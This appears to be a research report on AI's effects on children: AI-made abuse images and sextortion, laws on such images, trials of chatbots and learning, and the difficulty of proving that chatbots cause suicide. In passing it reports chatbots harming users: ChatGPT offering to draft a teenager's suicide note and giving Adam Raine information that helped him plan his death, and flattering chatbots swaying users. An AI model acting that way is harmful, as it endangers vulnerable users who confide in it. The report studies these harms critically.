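In sextortion, an offender threatens to publish a sexual image unless the victim sends money or more images. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, up 37% from 2024, and knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the US who killed themselves after becoming victims. Most of these figures are little evidence of AI's role, because NCMEC does not publish how many of the cases involved it. Two of the deaths that Hawkins described to the Senate were in 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

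NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender made a fake one to use as blackmail. Offenders can also use AI to create false accounts for approaching children.

AI-made images and sextortion seem to affect mostly different children. Girls appear in 97% of the AI images that the IWF assessed in 2025, while 95% of recent sextortion reports to Report Remove involve boys, according to the IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*. The rise in sextortion is therefore not a reliable measure of what image generators do.

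### What AI adds, and who is responsible

People faked nude photographs long before AI, but few 14-year-olds could do it convincingly. When a pupil uses a nudify app on a classmate, AI has probably made the abuse possible. It has probably also done so when a child refuses to send a nude picture and an offender fakes one to use as a threat, because without AI the offender would have had much less to threaten the child with.

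AI's contribution is harder to determine when the offender already had access to the child or a collection of real abuse images, because he might have abused someone anyway. The IWF says that AI material increases the risk of contact offending. This is plausible, but a rising count of images cannot confirm it, because the count does not measure how offenders behave.

The person who asks for the image is the most obviously responsible, since only that person intends the abuse. The operator of a nudify app also has little defence, because the app has hardly any other purpose. Responsibility is harder to assign for general image tools. Their makers can compare them to photo editors, and nobody blames a photo editor's maker for how people use it. But a company that runs its own generator receives every request and can refuse it, which the maker of a traditional photo editor cannot do. In Grok's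 case, the same business built the model, ran the service and owned the platform where the pictures spread, so it could have stepped in at any of these points.

A developer has less control over a model once anyone can download it. Before release, the developer can remove abuse images from the training data and test the model. The IWF points out that British law does not require companies to carry out or share such tests.

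### Laws on sexual images

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes, and has separate provisions for images of minors. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this rule. The removal rule has applied for only about half a year, which is too short to judge it. Images are also removed only after publication, when other people may already have saved them.

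US federal law already banned abuse images of real, identifiable children, including altered ones. Images of wholly invented children are a harder case because the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that the First Amendment protects some virtual images. Prosecutors can still use obscenity law against them. British law treats a realistic AI abuse image the same as a photograph.

Lawmakers have also begun to target the tools. Britain has made it a crime to modify or share an AI model built to produce abuse images, with a sentence of up to five years in prison, according to bdnews24.com. EU negotiators have agreed to criminalise similar conduct in every member state, along with possession of AI-generated abuse material, according to the IWF. Both measures cover systems built to produce such material, so they would probably not apply to a general product like Grok. *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes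 as Ofcom probes X* raises the same doubt about the British government's planned ban on nudify tools. Some of the general chatbot laws, which also ban sexual content for minors, apply to a wider range of products.

Authorities have had some success against nudify sites under older laws. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in 2024 for unfair business practices, and within a year ten of the sites had gone offline or become unavailable in California. But operators can reopen under another name or from another country, so the number of closed sites may overstate how much harder it has become for a pupil to find a working one.

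## Does using AI make children learn less?

Learning is one of the few areas where researchers have tested AI's effect on minors with large randomised experiments. They can randomly assign pupils to study with or without a chatbot, take the chatbot away, and give everyone the same exam hours or weeks later. Nobody could run a similar trial with suicide as the outcome, because it is rare and the researchers would have to step in before it happened. Claims that AI makes pupils learn more or less are therefore easier to test than claims that it drives them to self-harm, although the learning trials so far have produced conflicting results.

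The worry is that pupils who hand their work to AI won't acquire the skills they would have learned by doing it. The opposing argument starts from human tutoring, which raises achievement by about 0.3 standard deviations on average, one of the largest effects of anything schools do. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that intensive tutoring often costs several thousand dollars per pupil a year. A chatbot can explain the same step ten times for almost nothing, so it should be most helpful to children whose families can't pay for a tutor or help with homework themselves.

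### The Turkish experiment

The best-known evidence for the worry that AI makes children learn less comes from a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), published in a leading scientific journal in 2025, compared three ways of practising mathematics. The trial took place in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions in about fifty classrooms, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

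In each session, pupils solved practice problems on material they had already covered in class, then took an exam without any help. During practice, everyone had the textbook and course notes. One group had nothing else. A second group also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, and a third had "GPT Tutor", which, instead of full solutions, gave hints that teachers had helped to design. Both tools ran on GPT-4.

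| Condition | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These differences are relative, so if pupils without AI had averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, those with GPT Base would have averaged about 50. An earlier draft of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, explains that pupils often asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them, but used GPT Tutor to get help or check their own attempts. The pupils who copied did not notice that they were learning less.

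Pupils took the exam right after practising, so the trial shows that they learned less from a session with GPT Base than they would have from a textbook. It does not show that they lost skills they already had, or that the gap lasted. The model is also three years old. Current models make fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should help pupils who read the explanations, but those who copy the solutions would get no more practice than before.

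It is also unclear why GPT Tutor avoided the harm, because it both withheld answers and drew on teachers' knowledge of the problems. In a November 2026 review for Stanford University, Walker, Fesler and colleagues describe a trial with 199 US college students that suggests withholding answers may not be the reason. Students who immediately received the right answer and an explanation did better on a later test than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints.

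### Better explanations, less study

A newer experiment with an ordinary chatbot found a benefit. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On an immediate test taken without AI, students who had access to ChatGPT while studying scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead.

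Most of these students used ChatGPT to explain things. Contractor and Reyes used the chat logs to classify how students used it, and found that only 9% of the AI users had it do the work for them. Those students handed in better essays at first, but the advantage had gone when they wrote another essay without AI a week later. This fits the idea that the harm to learning comes from copying. However, the students chose how to use ChatGPT, and those who delegated the essay may have cared less about the subject.

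The experiment also differed from homework because the researchers gave all students the same amount of time and paid them according to how well they did, so students had little to gain from finishing early. Walker and colleagues summarise a trial in which 85 Brazilian undergraduates chose how long to spend preparing a presentation. Those with ChatGPT reported 3.2 hours of work and the others 5.8 hours, and the ChatGPT group scored lower on a surprise test 45 days later. So students may well learn more per minute with a chatbot but less overall, because they stop sooner.

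Something similar may have happened at the University of Maryland, which tested its own AI assistant before offering it to all 40,000 students. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that 15 instructors, picked at random from 30, added it to their courses. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) found that students in those courses were much less active on the course website. Compared with students in other sections of the same course, their final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile. But with only 30 instructors, a few strict graders could have affected the result. The estimate across all courses was also smaller and only weakly significant.

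The largest study of ordinary use suggests that high school pupils are cutting their study time too. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on an interactive graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to time spent on graph problems by 31.3% among high school pupils, 26.9% among college students and 9.0% among middle school pupils. They detected no change among fifth graders, who are about ten.

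In college placement tests, response times on word problems also fell in unsupervised tests but not in supervised ones, which makes AI use the most likely explanation. In the supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems. That would take a student from 60% correct to roughly 53%, though the true fall in the odds could plausibly be from 2% to 44%. Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who had used AI, and the study times and test results come from separate datasets. The test results also cover only people entering college, so the study shows that high school pupils spend less time on these problems but not that they learn less.

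### Trials of AI tutors

Several developers have built AI tutors meant to make pupils think. Four randomised trials have tested such tutors on pupils in the middle years of school. The products tested were Khan Academy's Khanmigo, a research platform called NUMI, and two systems based on Google's models.

| Tutor | Pupils | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo | 18 Tennessee middle schools, two years | Usual remedial mathematics | Up by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year |
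| NUMI | Over 6,000 in Tennessee, one assignment | The same software without AI | No clear overall gain a week later |
| Gemini Guided Learning | 1,423 in Sierra Leone, eight weeks | Ordinary lessons | Up by 0.26 standard deviations |
| LearnLM | 165 in five UK schools, seven weeks | Human tutors | 66.2% solved new problems, against 60.7% |

The small gain with Khanmigo may have had nothing to do with AI, since Oreopoulos and Low found that it was about what earlier research would predict from practising on Khan Academy without the tutor. Almost every pupil tried Khanmigo, but the typical pupil sent it no messages on two-thirds of the days they practised, and only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The trial is mainly evidence that pupils make little use of a tutor when it is optional. Khan Academy's leaders have conceded that Khanmigo was "a non-event"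 for most students.

The NUMI trial isolates AI's effect much better, because both groups used otherwise identical software. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) found that pupils with the AI tutor answered fewer questions but recovered better from mistakes. Among pupils who had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, those with AI scored about three percentage points higher a week later on the first exercise they had practised. That result is borderline and could be due to chance, since the researchers looked at several outcomes.

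The two better results came from trials that kept adults closely involved. In Sierra Leone, teachers set the objectives and led class discussions, while pupils worked with the AI in pairs. In the British trial (Google and Eedi, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, 2025), an expert tutor checked each of the AI's messages before the pupil saw it. Google helped to run both trials, so independent ones would be useful. The same pattern may hold in universities. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit from AI that instructors had designed.

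The broadest summary also supports combining AI with a teacher. *LLAMA LIMA* (Strohmaier, Bödefeld and colleagues, 2026) pools experiments on learning mathematics with generative AI and is updated every two months. The November version covers 37 studies and finds an average gain of 0.52 standard deviations. The gain was 0.68 where AI supplemented a teacher and 0.09 where it replaced one, although only four studies tested replacement.

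An average of 0.52 is probably too optimistic a forecast for schools. The 37 studies had 6,061 participants in total, about as many as the NUMI trial alone, and the ones that randomised individual students averaged 0.35. Earlier summaries in this field have also proved unreliable. In April 2026 a journal retracted one of the most cited, by Wang and Fan, which had reported large benefits from ChatGPT. Within six days of its publication, other researchers had reanalysed its data and found signs that studies with disappointing results were missing.

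Teachers' use of AI can also affect their pupils. In a trial with 193 teachers in Turkey, giving them a chatbot lowered their pupils' motivation. Average exam scores did not change overall, but they fell among pupils of the weaker teachers. Alp Sungu, who worked on both Turkish trials, told FutureEd's *From the Field* that teachers may be using AI to replace their own work "with very minimal interaction".

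### Do the pupils with the least support gain most?

There is little evidence so far that AI tutors help disadvantaged pupils more than others. The gain in Sierra Leone is encouraging because most families there cannot get a good human tutor, but pupils in the trial who were already stronger at mathematics gained more. At Maryland, the estimated losses were greater among students whose parents had not been to college. In a programming course that Walker and colleagues review, access to ChatGPT widened the gap between students who knew little at the start and the rest. This makes sense if a pupil has to understand a subject fairly well to ask a good question or spot a bad answer.

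Some tutor designs may avoid this problem. In a trial with 770 Taiwanese high school students, a tutor that adapted the order of the exercises to each student helped beginners and students at lower-ranked schools most. In Arizona, many pupils who were still learning English used a tutor called Goblins, which can speak Spanish and appears as a cartoon of the pupil's own teacher. Barshay reports that those who solved at least two problems a week with it had higher test scores than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. The study did not randomly assign how much pupils used the tutor, so the regular users may just have been more motivated.

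Younger children might benefit more than teenagers. Strohmaier and colleagues estimate a gain of 0.83 standard deviations in primary education and 0.33 in secondary, but each estimate is based on only 12 studies. The studies are about mathematics lessons, so their results can't be applied to AI toys, which small children use for play.

### Cheating and the feeling of thinking less

Surveys of cheating are much weaker evidence about learning than the trials are. Rismanchian and colleagues cite surveys in which high school students admitted to about as much AI-related dishonesty as before ChatGPT. They also cite surveys designed to make people more candid, in which 20% to 34% of college students said they had used AI to cheat, though it's not clear whether those students did so once or every week. Students also disagree about what counts as cheating. Even an accurate figure would measure rule-breaking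 rather than learning, because a pupil can cheat on an essay about a book they know well, or learn nothing from a chatbot that the teacher told them to use.

Pupils are also unreliable judges of how AI affects their own minds. The teenagers in Pew's survey who feared a loss of critical thinking were predicting AI's effect on society, not describing its effect on themselves. When researchers have compared pupils' impressions of how AI affects them with test results, the pupils have often been wrong, usually by overrating AI. Walker and colleagues describe an experiment in which 344 pupils in England, aged 14 and 15, studied texts by taking notes, using a chatbot or doing both. The pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it helped more, but those who used only the chatbot understood and remembered the least.

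### The "brain activity" study

In 2025 many newspapers reported that ChatGPT reduces brain activity, based on an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues. Participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools while researchers recorded electrical activity from their scalps. Patterns of activity differed between the groups. According to Walker and colleagues, 83% of the ChatGPT users could not quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% of the others.

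The study had only 55 participants, all university students or staff, so it is very weak evidence about children. A difference in brain activity during a task also doesn't measure damage, since anyone who does less of the work will probably show less of the related activity. The memory result is more informative, but unsurprisingly, people can't quote sentences they didn't write. The experiment supports the modest claim that people take in less of an essay when a chatbot drafts it. The Turkish trial is better evidence that this matters for learning, because it had many more participants, tested teenagers and measured what they could do afterwards.

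### The Brookings report

In January 2026 the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, published *A New Direction for Students in an AI World* after a year-long study. The report's main conclusion is that, for now, "the risks of utilizing AI in education overshadow its benefits" (quoted in fitzyhistory, 2026, *What Brookings Gets Right About AI in Schools*). Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, praises the report's breadth but objects that it does not systematically weigh evidence by quality or type, so readers can't easily tell which warnings come from experiments and which from opinion.

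The conclusion is best read as expert judgement, because it covers children's development as well as their learning, and no experiment has measured all of those effects together. Trials directly support a narrower claim. Stanford SCALE's *AI is in nearly every classroom* reports that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found in 2026 that pupils often produce better work with AI, but that the gains often disappear, and sometimes reverse, once pupils have to work without it.

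The OECD's finding is about tests taken soon after pupils stop using AI, while much of the concern about children's development is about effects over years. The follow-up tests in these trials came days or weeks after the pupils had used AI, and Walker and colleagues found no good evidence on whether any gains last. A pupil who copies answers at 13 might catch up easily at 14, or might struggle with later work that builds on the missing skill.

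## Why is it hard to show that an AI product caused harm?

Nobody can observe how a teenager who died would have fared over the same year without a chatbot, so it is hard to show whether the chatbot contributed to the death. Researchers instead compare groups of young people, but those groups may already have differed in other ways. Suicide is also so rare that a fair comparison can require millions of people. Companies hold most of the useful records.

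### What general causation asks

General causation means that a product can cause a given kind of harm at all. Taken literally, this is a low bar. People can talk each other into harming themselves, and it would be odd if the same words from a chatbot never had that effect. Experiments have shown that a flattering chatbot can change how people feel about their friends and their quarrels. Researchers know much less about how often chatbots cause serious harm, and whether they prevent more of it than they cause. JCOTS found little scientific evidence of population-wide causal links between chatbots' design and emotional harm. That is a fair summary, but general causation doesn't require a population-wide link.

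A chatbot can also do harm without starting an illness. Nagata and colleagues describe a review of documented cases of psychosis that distinguished several roles a chatbot might play: setting off new symptoms, strengthening early ones, helping a user develop a delusion, or merely being what the delusion is about. In the last case, the chatbot may make little difference, because the person might otherwise have had a delusion about something else, such as a neighbour.

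Scientists can prove cause without an experiment. They showed that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke. But heavy smokers had well over ten times the risk of non-smokers, a gap too large for hidden differences between the two groups to explain easily, and cigarettes stayed much the same for decades. A chatbot's effect on suicide, if there is one, is probably far smaller, and chatbots change every few months.

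### How many deaths would coincidence produce?

When a teenager who used a chatbot every day dies by suicide, the daily use suggests that the chatbot may have played a part. The more common daily use is among teenagers, the weaker that evidence is.

In 2024, 487 people aged 10 to 14 and 2,106 aged 15 to 19 died by suicide in the United States, or 2,593 in all. These figures come from the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026), which draws on final data from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. Pew found that 28% of teenagers use chatbots daily. Suppose that this percentage holds for everyone aged 10 to 19, and that chatbots have no effect on suicide at all. About 28% of those who die will still be daily users, because 28% of everyone is:

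0.28 × 2,593 ≈ 726 deaths a year, or about two a day.

By the same reasoning, about 230 of the dead would be Character.AI users, since 9% of teenagers use it. Many would leave chat logs, and some logs would contain conversations about death, because unhappy people often talk about what is making them unhappy.

The figure of 726 is rough. Pew surveyed 13- to 17-year-olds in 2025, while the deaths are from 2024 and include 18- and 19-year-olds. The provisional count for 2025 in *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) doesn't help much because it combines suicides at all ages. But a better estimate would still be in the hundreds, far more than the number of deaths that have led to lawsuits.

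Chatbots may still be harmful, but a count of suicides among users means little without the number expected by chance. The share of all suicides that occur among daily users is more informative. If daily use doubled the risk of suicide, that share would be about 44% instead of 28%. But death certificates don't record chatbot use, so the share can't be calculated from official statistics.

The calculation also treats all daily use alike. Coincidence can explain why a boy who died had been using ChatGPT, but not why it offered to draft his suicide note. Evidence about what a chatbot wrote therefore has to be judged separately from evidence that a child used one.

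### Other causes

Even if daily chatbot users accounted for well over 28% of teenage suicides, this would not prove that chatbots were the cause, because of confounding. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on suicide, a fifth of teenagers are depressed, depression makes suicide five times as likely, and depressed teenagers are twice as likely as others to use a chatbot daily. A third of daily users will then be depressed, compared with 15% of everyone else. Daily users will have a suicide rate about 47% higher than other teenagers and will account for 36% of the deaths. A newspaper could report both figures accurately, and most readers would wrongly conclude that chatbots cause suicide.

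Researchers can adjust for depression, in effect by comparing depressed users with depressed non-users, but only if they have measured it. Many depressed teenagers have never seen a doctor, so a study may not identify them as depressed. Family life, the likely confounder in the Jed Foundation's survey, is even harder to measure with a questionnaire.

Trouble at school is another possible confounder. In a study cited by Nagata and colleagues, adolescents who had more trouble with planning and self-control were more likely to use generative AI and found it more useful for schoolwork. Those difficulties lead to bad grades and arguments with teachers whether or not a pupil uses a chatbot. Use of other media is also a possible confounder. A study that recorded only Juliana Peralta's chatbot use would have missed her posts on Discord and TikTok.

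Heavy users of chatbots may differ from light users from the start. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot over six months of 2024. Those who became frequent users already wrote to it differently in their early conversations, and individuals changed their habits very little over time. The study examined the tasks people gave the chatbot, not their health, and did not look at minors separately. Still, a difference between heavy and light users may not be the result of heavy use.

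Researchers can also adjust for too much. If a chatbot makes a teenager lonely, and the loneliness makes him suicidal, a researcher who compares only equally lonely teenagers will leave out part of the harm she is trying to measure. To avoid this, she has to know whether the loneliness came before the chatbot use, which a cross-sectional study can't show.

### Illness that begins unnoticed

Researchers usually test for reverse causation by checking whether the chatbot use or the illness came first, but this can mislead because mental illness often begins long before anyone diagnoses it. According to Nagata and colleagues, mental disorders most commonly start at about 14 and a half, and the early phase of schizophrenia and similar illnesses usually occurs in adolescence or early adulthood. A 15-year-old in that phase might withdraw from friends and spend his nights talking to a chatbot for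 months before he sees a doctor. His medical record would show heavy chatbot use first and psychosis second, even if the illness had led to the use.

Drug researchers know this problem well. When people take painkillers for pain from an undiagnosed cancer, the painkillers can look like a cause of the cancer.

In the Chinese study of schoolchildren, distress came before dependence on AI. Even if the data were recent, that would not show that chatbots are harmless, because a product that attracts distressed children has more opportunities to harm them than one that attracts contented children.

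### Why deaths need such large studies

Suppose that 6.5 of every 100,000 young people who don't use chatbots die by suicide each year, and that using chatbots raises the rate by 20%, to 7.8. The first figure is an assumption, but it is close to the 6.3 that the Children's Safety Network's *Suicide Deaths* (2026) gives for Americans aged 10 to 19 in 2021–2024. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which they call 80% power, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting one that doesn't exist. For a rare outcome and two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

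n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates and 7.85 follows from the chosen error rates. With p₁ = 0.000065 and p₂ = 0.000078, n comes to about 6.6 million. Researchers would have to follow both groups for a year, a total of 13 million people, or about three in ten Americans aged 10 to 19. The result would depend on the difference between roughly 430 deaths in one group and 520 in the other.

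KFF's *Suicide Deaths* (2026), an analysis by a US health policy organisation, gives a lower rate of 5.7 per 100,000 for adolescents in 2024. At that rate, the required sample rises to 7.6 million per group. It would be much smaller for a larger effect or a more common outcome.

| Outcome within a year | Assumed rate without chatbots | Increase to detect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
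| Death by suicide | 6.5 per 100,000 | 20% | 6.6 million |
| Death by suicide | 6.5 per 100,000 | 100% | 360,000 |
| Suicide attempt that needed medical treatment | 2% | 20% | 21,000 |
| Any self-reported suicide attempt | 9% | 20% | 4,300 |

The rates for attempts come from a 2023 survey of US high school students, cited in *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues. A university could easily run a study with 4,300 people in each group. But researchers would expect fewer than one death a year in that study, so finding no difference in deaths would mean almost nothing.

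However, counting suicide attempts is an imperfect substitute for counting deaths. The American Association of Suicidology estimates that, across all ages, females make three attempts for every one by a male, but almost four males die by suicide for every female. If a chatbot led more girls to attempt suicide, the number of deaths might barely change. Counting attempts might also miss the harm if a chatbot made boys' attempts more dangerous but not much more frequent.

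### Can national trends help?

National statistics cover enough people to look for an effect of chatbots, but they don't separate that effect from other causes. Singichetti and colleagues report that among 12- to 17-year-olds, suspected suicide attempts fell from 99.6 per 10,000 emergency department visits in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025. Chatbots became popular during those years, but the timing is weak evidence that they caused either the fall or the later rise. Singichetti and colleagues suggest that the fall may partly reflect the end of the pandemic's disruption, and they stress that suicide attempts have no single cause.

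Longer-term trends show how much factors other than AI matter. Williams (2026), in *Girls’ suicide rate among ages 10 to 14 soars, study finds*, reported that the suicide rate among US girls aged 10 to 14 more than quadrupled between 2007 and 2024, but ChatGPT existed for only the last two of those years.

National figures can still provide evidence against a very large effect. If 28% of young people used chatbots daily and this doubled their risk of suicide, the overall suicide rate among young people would rise by 28% unless something else pushed it down, and a rise that large would be hard to miss. But if daily use increased the risk by 20%, the overall rate would rise by less than 6%. Normal variation could easily hide an increase of that size, since the rate among 15- to 24-year-olds fell by more than 10% between 2021 and 2022 alone. The increase would still mean well over a hundred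 extra deaths a year among people aged 10 to 19.

### When harm and benefit cancel out

Even a sufficiently large study can miss deaths that a chatbot caused. Suppose a million young people use a chatbot, and 65 of them would have died by suicide that year without it. If the chatbot prevents 30 of those deaths but causes 30 others, the total is still 65. A perfect experiment would correctly find no net effect, although the chatbot caused 30 deaths.

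The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But chatbots could plausibly help some users and harm others. Some Replika users report that it stopped their suicidal thoughts, while ChatGPT gave Adam Raine information that helped him plan his death.

In this example, withdrawing the chatbot would prevent 30 deaths but lead to 30 others. If the features that caused deaths were different from those that prevented them, it would be better to change only the harmful ones. If the chatbot's warmth and constant availability both caused and prevented deaths, that fix would not be available, and it would be more important to know which users are at risk.

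Zuromski and colleagues want studies large enough to show whom chatbots help and whom they harm. They suggest comparing users by how ill they were to begin with, what other support they have, and whether their parents know about the chatbot. This is sensible but expensive, because each subgroup needs roughly as many people as the whole study would otherwise have needed. Researchers who test 20 subgroups should also expect about one to show a "significant" effect by chance, so they ought to name their subgroups in advance.

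### Who gets counted

Reports of harm are selective. JCOTS notes that The New York Times documented more than 50 cases of psychological crisis associated with chatbot use within about a year, but this count, like that of the reported deaths, can't show how common such crises are. Companies can also choose which of their statistics to publish.

One way around this is to study a large set of conversations that weren't chosen because something went wrong. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach with 620,699 ChatGPT conversations, using a language model to score each one for how central mental health was and whether the user was asking for help.

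Under a strict definition, which required an identifiable real person to explicitly ask for help with a psychological problem, 1,317 conversations (0.21%) concerned mental health. Under a broad definition, which included any conversation that touched on mental health even slightly, the number was 30,394 (4.90%), about 23 times as many.

Different sides can quote very different figures partly because some count messages and others count people. McBain and colleagues contrast OpenAI's estimate that 0.01% of messages in a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania with Common Sense Media's finding that 72% of teenagers have used AI companions. These figures also cover very different behaviour. If every teenager sent 10,000 messages, including one about a crisis, a company could say that 0.01% of messages were affected, and a campaigner could say that 100% of teenagers were.

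### A 5% error rate

The broad figure of 4.90% could consist entirely of false alarms, judging only by the model's measured error rate. When McBain and colleagues compared the language model with human reviewers on 370 conversations, its specificity was 95%, meaning that it wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations that were not about mental health. At that rate, if none of the 620,699 conversations had been about mental health, the model would still have flagged about 31,035 of them, slightly more than the 30,394 it flagged under the broad definition.

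The model's flags are probably more reliable than that. In the checked sample, 67% of the conversations it flagged were about mental health. But the published accuracy figures imply that it flagged about 14% of that sample, nearly three times the share it flagged in the full dataset. Either the sample wasn't typical or the check used a different cut-off from the broad definition.

A sample of 370 is also too small to measure the error rate precisely. If the model wrongly flagged 3% of irrelevant conversations instead of 5%, the true share about mental health would be roughly 2.3%. The paper's margin of error for the broad figure, 4.84% to 4.95%, reflects only which conversations happened to be sampled, so it makes the estimate look far more certain than it is.

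The strict definition must have a much lower rate of false alarms, since the model flagged only 0.21% of conversations in total, but the published check did not test that definition separately. Both percentages remain doubtful, though the finding that definitions matter still holds despite these problems.

The same arithmetic applies to any safety system that scans for rare events. If one in 1,000 teenagers on a service were in immediate danger, a detector that caught all of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 50 false alarms for every real emergency.

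### Whose conversations were they?

The data in the study by McBain and colleagues don't show how often adolescents discuss mental health with chatbots, though its abstract says the study evaluates this. The conversations come from WildChat, a collection whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT's models, with no account required, to anyone who agreed to the publication of their chats (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024, *WildChat*). The collection records each user's country, state, scrambled internet address and browser details, but not age. McBain and colleagues report no ages either, so the results describe people of all ages in unknown proportions.

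WildChat's users are unusual in other ways. Zhao and colleagues think most of them probably worked in or around information technology, and that anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid elsewhere. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the version McBain and colleagues used, WildChat-4.8M, overrepresents heavy users. Its later months also contain a lot of automated traffic, such as identical requests to translate different texts. Automated requests would lower the share of conversations about mental health, but anonymity might raise it.

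*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of the stories people write with chatbots, nevertheless says WildChat is probably the best public dataset available. The paper explains that researchers began building such datasets because companies disclose so little about what people do with their products.

### What the companies know

A company that runs a chatbot has most of the data that outside researchers lack. It can store every message with the time it arrived, the user's stated or estimated age, and any warning from its safety system. It can also tell whether a user clicked on a link to a crisis line. Zuromski and colleagues point out that outside researchers can't see those clicks, so nobody has independently checked whether the referrals that count in a chatbot's favor in safety tests lead young people to use the services.

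Companies have a good reason to be careful about sharing data, since a teenager's most private conversations should not circulate among universities. They also have a self-interested reason, since the data might help someone sue them. The experiment by OpenAI and MIT showed that companies and researchers can collaborate, but a company that volunteers its data can choose which questions to allow.

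Zuromski and colleagues describe two ways to study conversations without a company's help. Participants can download their chat histories and share them with researchers, but this takes some effort and lets participants leave out anything embarrassing. Researchers can also run their own chatbot on a publicly available model and record every conversation in full, but teenagers may not talk to a university's chatbot as they would to their usual one.

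Companies also know exactly when their products change, information that outsiders often lack. Researchers who recruited ChatGPT users in spring 2025 and followed them for a year would have started by studying GPT-4o. In August OpenAI introduced GPT-5, and in September it added parental controls. If the participants were sadder by the following spring, the researchers would struggle to tell which version was responsible, or whether losing the old one had upset people who were attached to it. Records of who received which version, and when, would make this much easier to determine.

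### Randomly assigned safeguards

The most convincing evidence would come from experiments in which companies randomly assigned users to different versions of a safeguard. This avoids the ethical problem of exposing children to something harmful for an experiment, as long as every version meets current standards and nobody yet knows which is best.

Crisis referrals would be a good first thing to test. Zuromski and colleagues cite interviews with adults who had turned to a chatbot in a crisis. None reported using a crisis line, although the chatbots had recommended one, and some found the recommendation distressing. An alternative is a "warm handoff", in which the chatbot connects the user directly to a human counsellor. A company could give half its users in crisis the usual phone number and the other half a direct connection, then count how many in each group spoke to someone.

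Large companies might even be able to study deaths this way. Suppose 100 in every 100,000 users who tell a chatbot about suicidal plans die within a year, which is only a guess. An experiment would then need about 350,000 people per group to detect a 20% reduction in deaths. OpenAI has estimated that about 1.2 million people of all ages have such conversations in a single week. An experiment limited to minors would have considerably fewer people to draw on.

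These experiments rely on people staying with the version they receive. A teenager who dislikes the new safeguard might move to another company's chatbot, and the first company would see only that he had stopped mentioning suicide. Even if an experiment shows that a safeguard works, it doesn't show whether teenagers would be better off with no chatbot at all.

### Sudden changes

When a company suddenly restricts a product, as Character.AI did for minors in late 2025, researchers can use the change as a rough experiment. They might compare 16- and 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18- and 19-year-olds, who kept it. If the younger group's mental health improved relative to the older group's, that would be evidence that the product had been harming them.

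This method assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is doubtful for people who are leaving school and home at different times. Researchers can check whether the groups did so in earlier years, but not whether they would have continued to. The method also requires that the younger users really stopped. If many lied about their age or switched to another companion, the study would underestimate the effect.

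Even a clear result from a study that took chatbots away from teenagers would need careful interpretation, because losing a chatbot after a year of daily conversation is different from never having had one. A teenager might feel worse for a month and better after six, so a study that ended too early could make a harmful product look protective.

### Following the same person

Studies that measure the same teenagers many times can compare each one with himself over time. Factors that don't change, such as his genes or a difficult childhood, can't explain why he feels worse on some days than on others. This is the main advantage of the study of high-risk adolescents that Zuromski and colleagues propose, which would pair frequent surveys with chat transcripts.

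The method assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. If a girl's boyfriend leaves her in the afternoon, she may talk to a chatbot that evening and have suicidal thoughts that night, and the chatbot will seem to have caused them even if the breakup did. Transcripts would help, because she would probably mention the breakup. Researchers also have to guess how long an effect takes, since hourly surveys may detect the effect of a frightening reply but miss a slow loss of friends.

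If researchers read that a teenage participant is at risk of suicide, they have to act, and their help may prevent the outcome they are studying. Helping is the right choice, but it makes the study less like ordinary life.

### Starting from the deaths

In a psychological autopsy, researchers use interviews with family and friends, medical records and other documents to reconstruct the life of someone who died by suicide. They do the same for a comparison group and look for differences. Chat logs would add a source that doesn't rely on anyone's memory.

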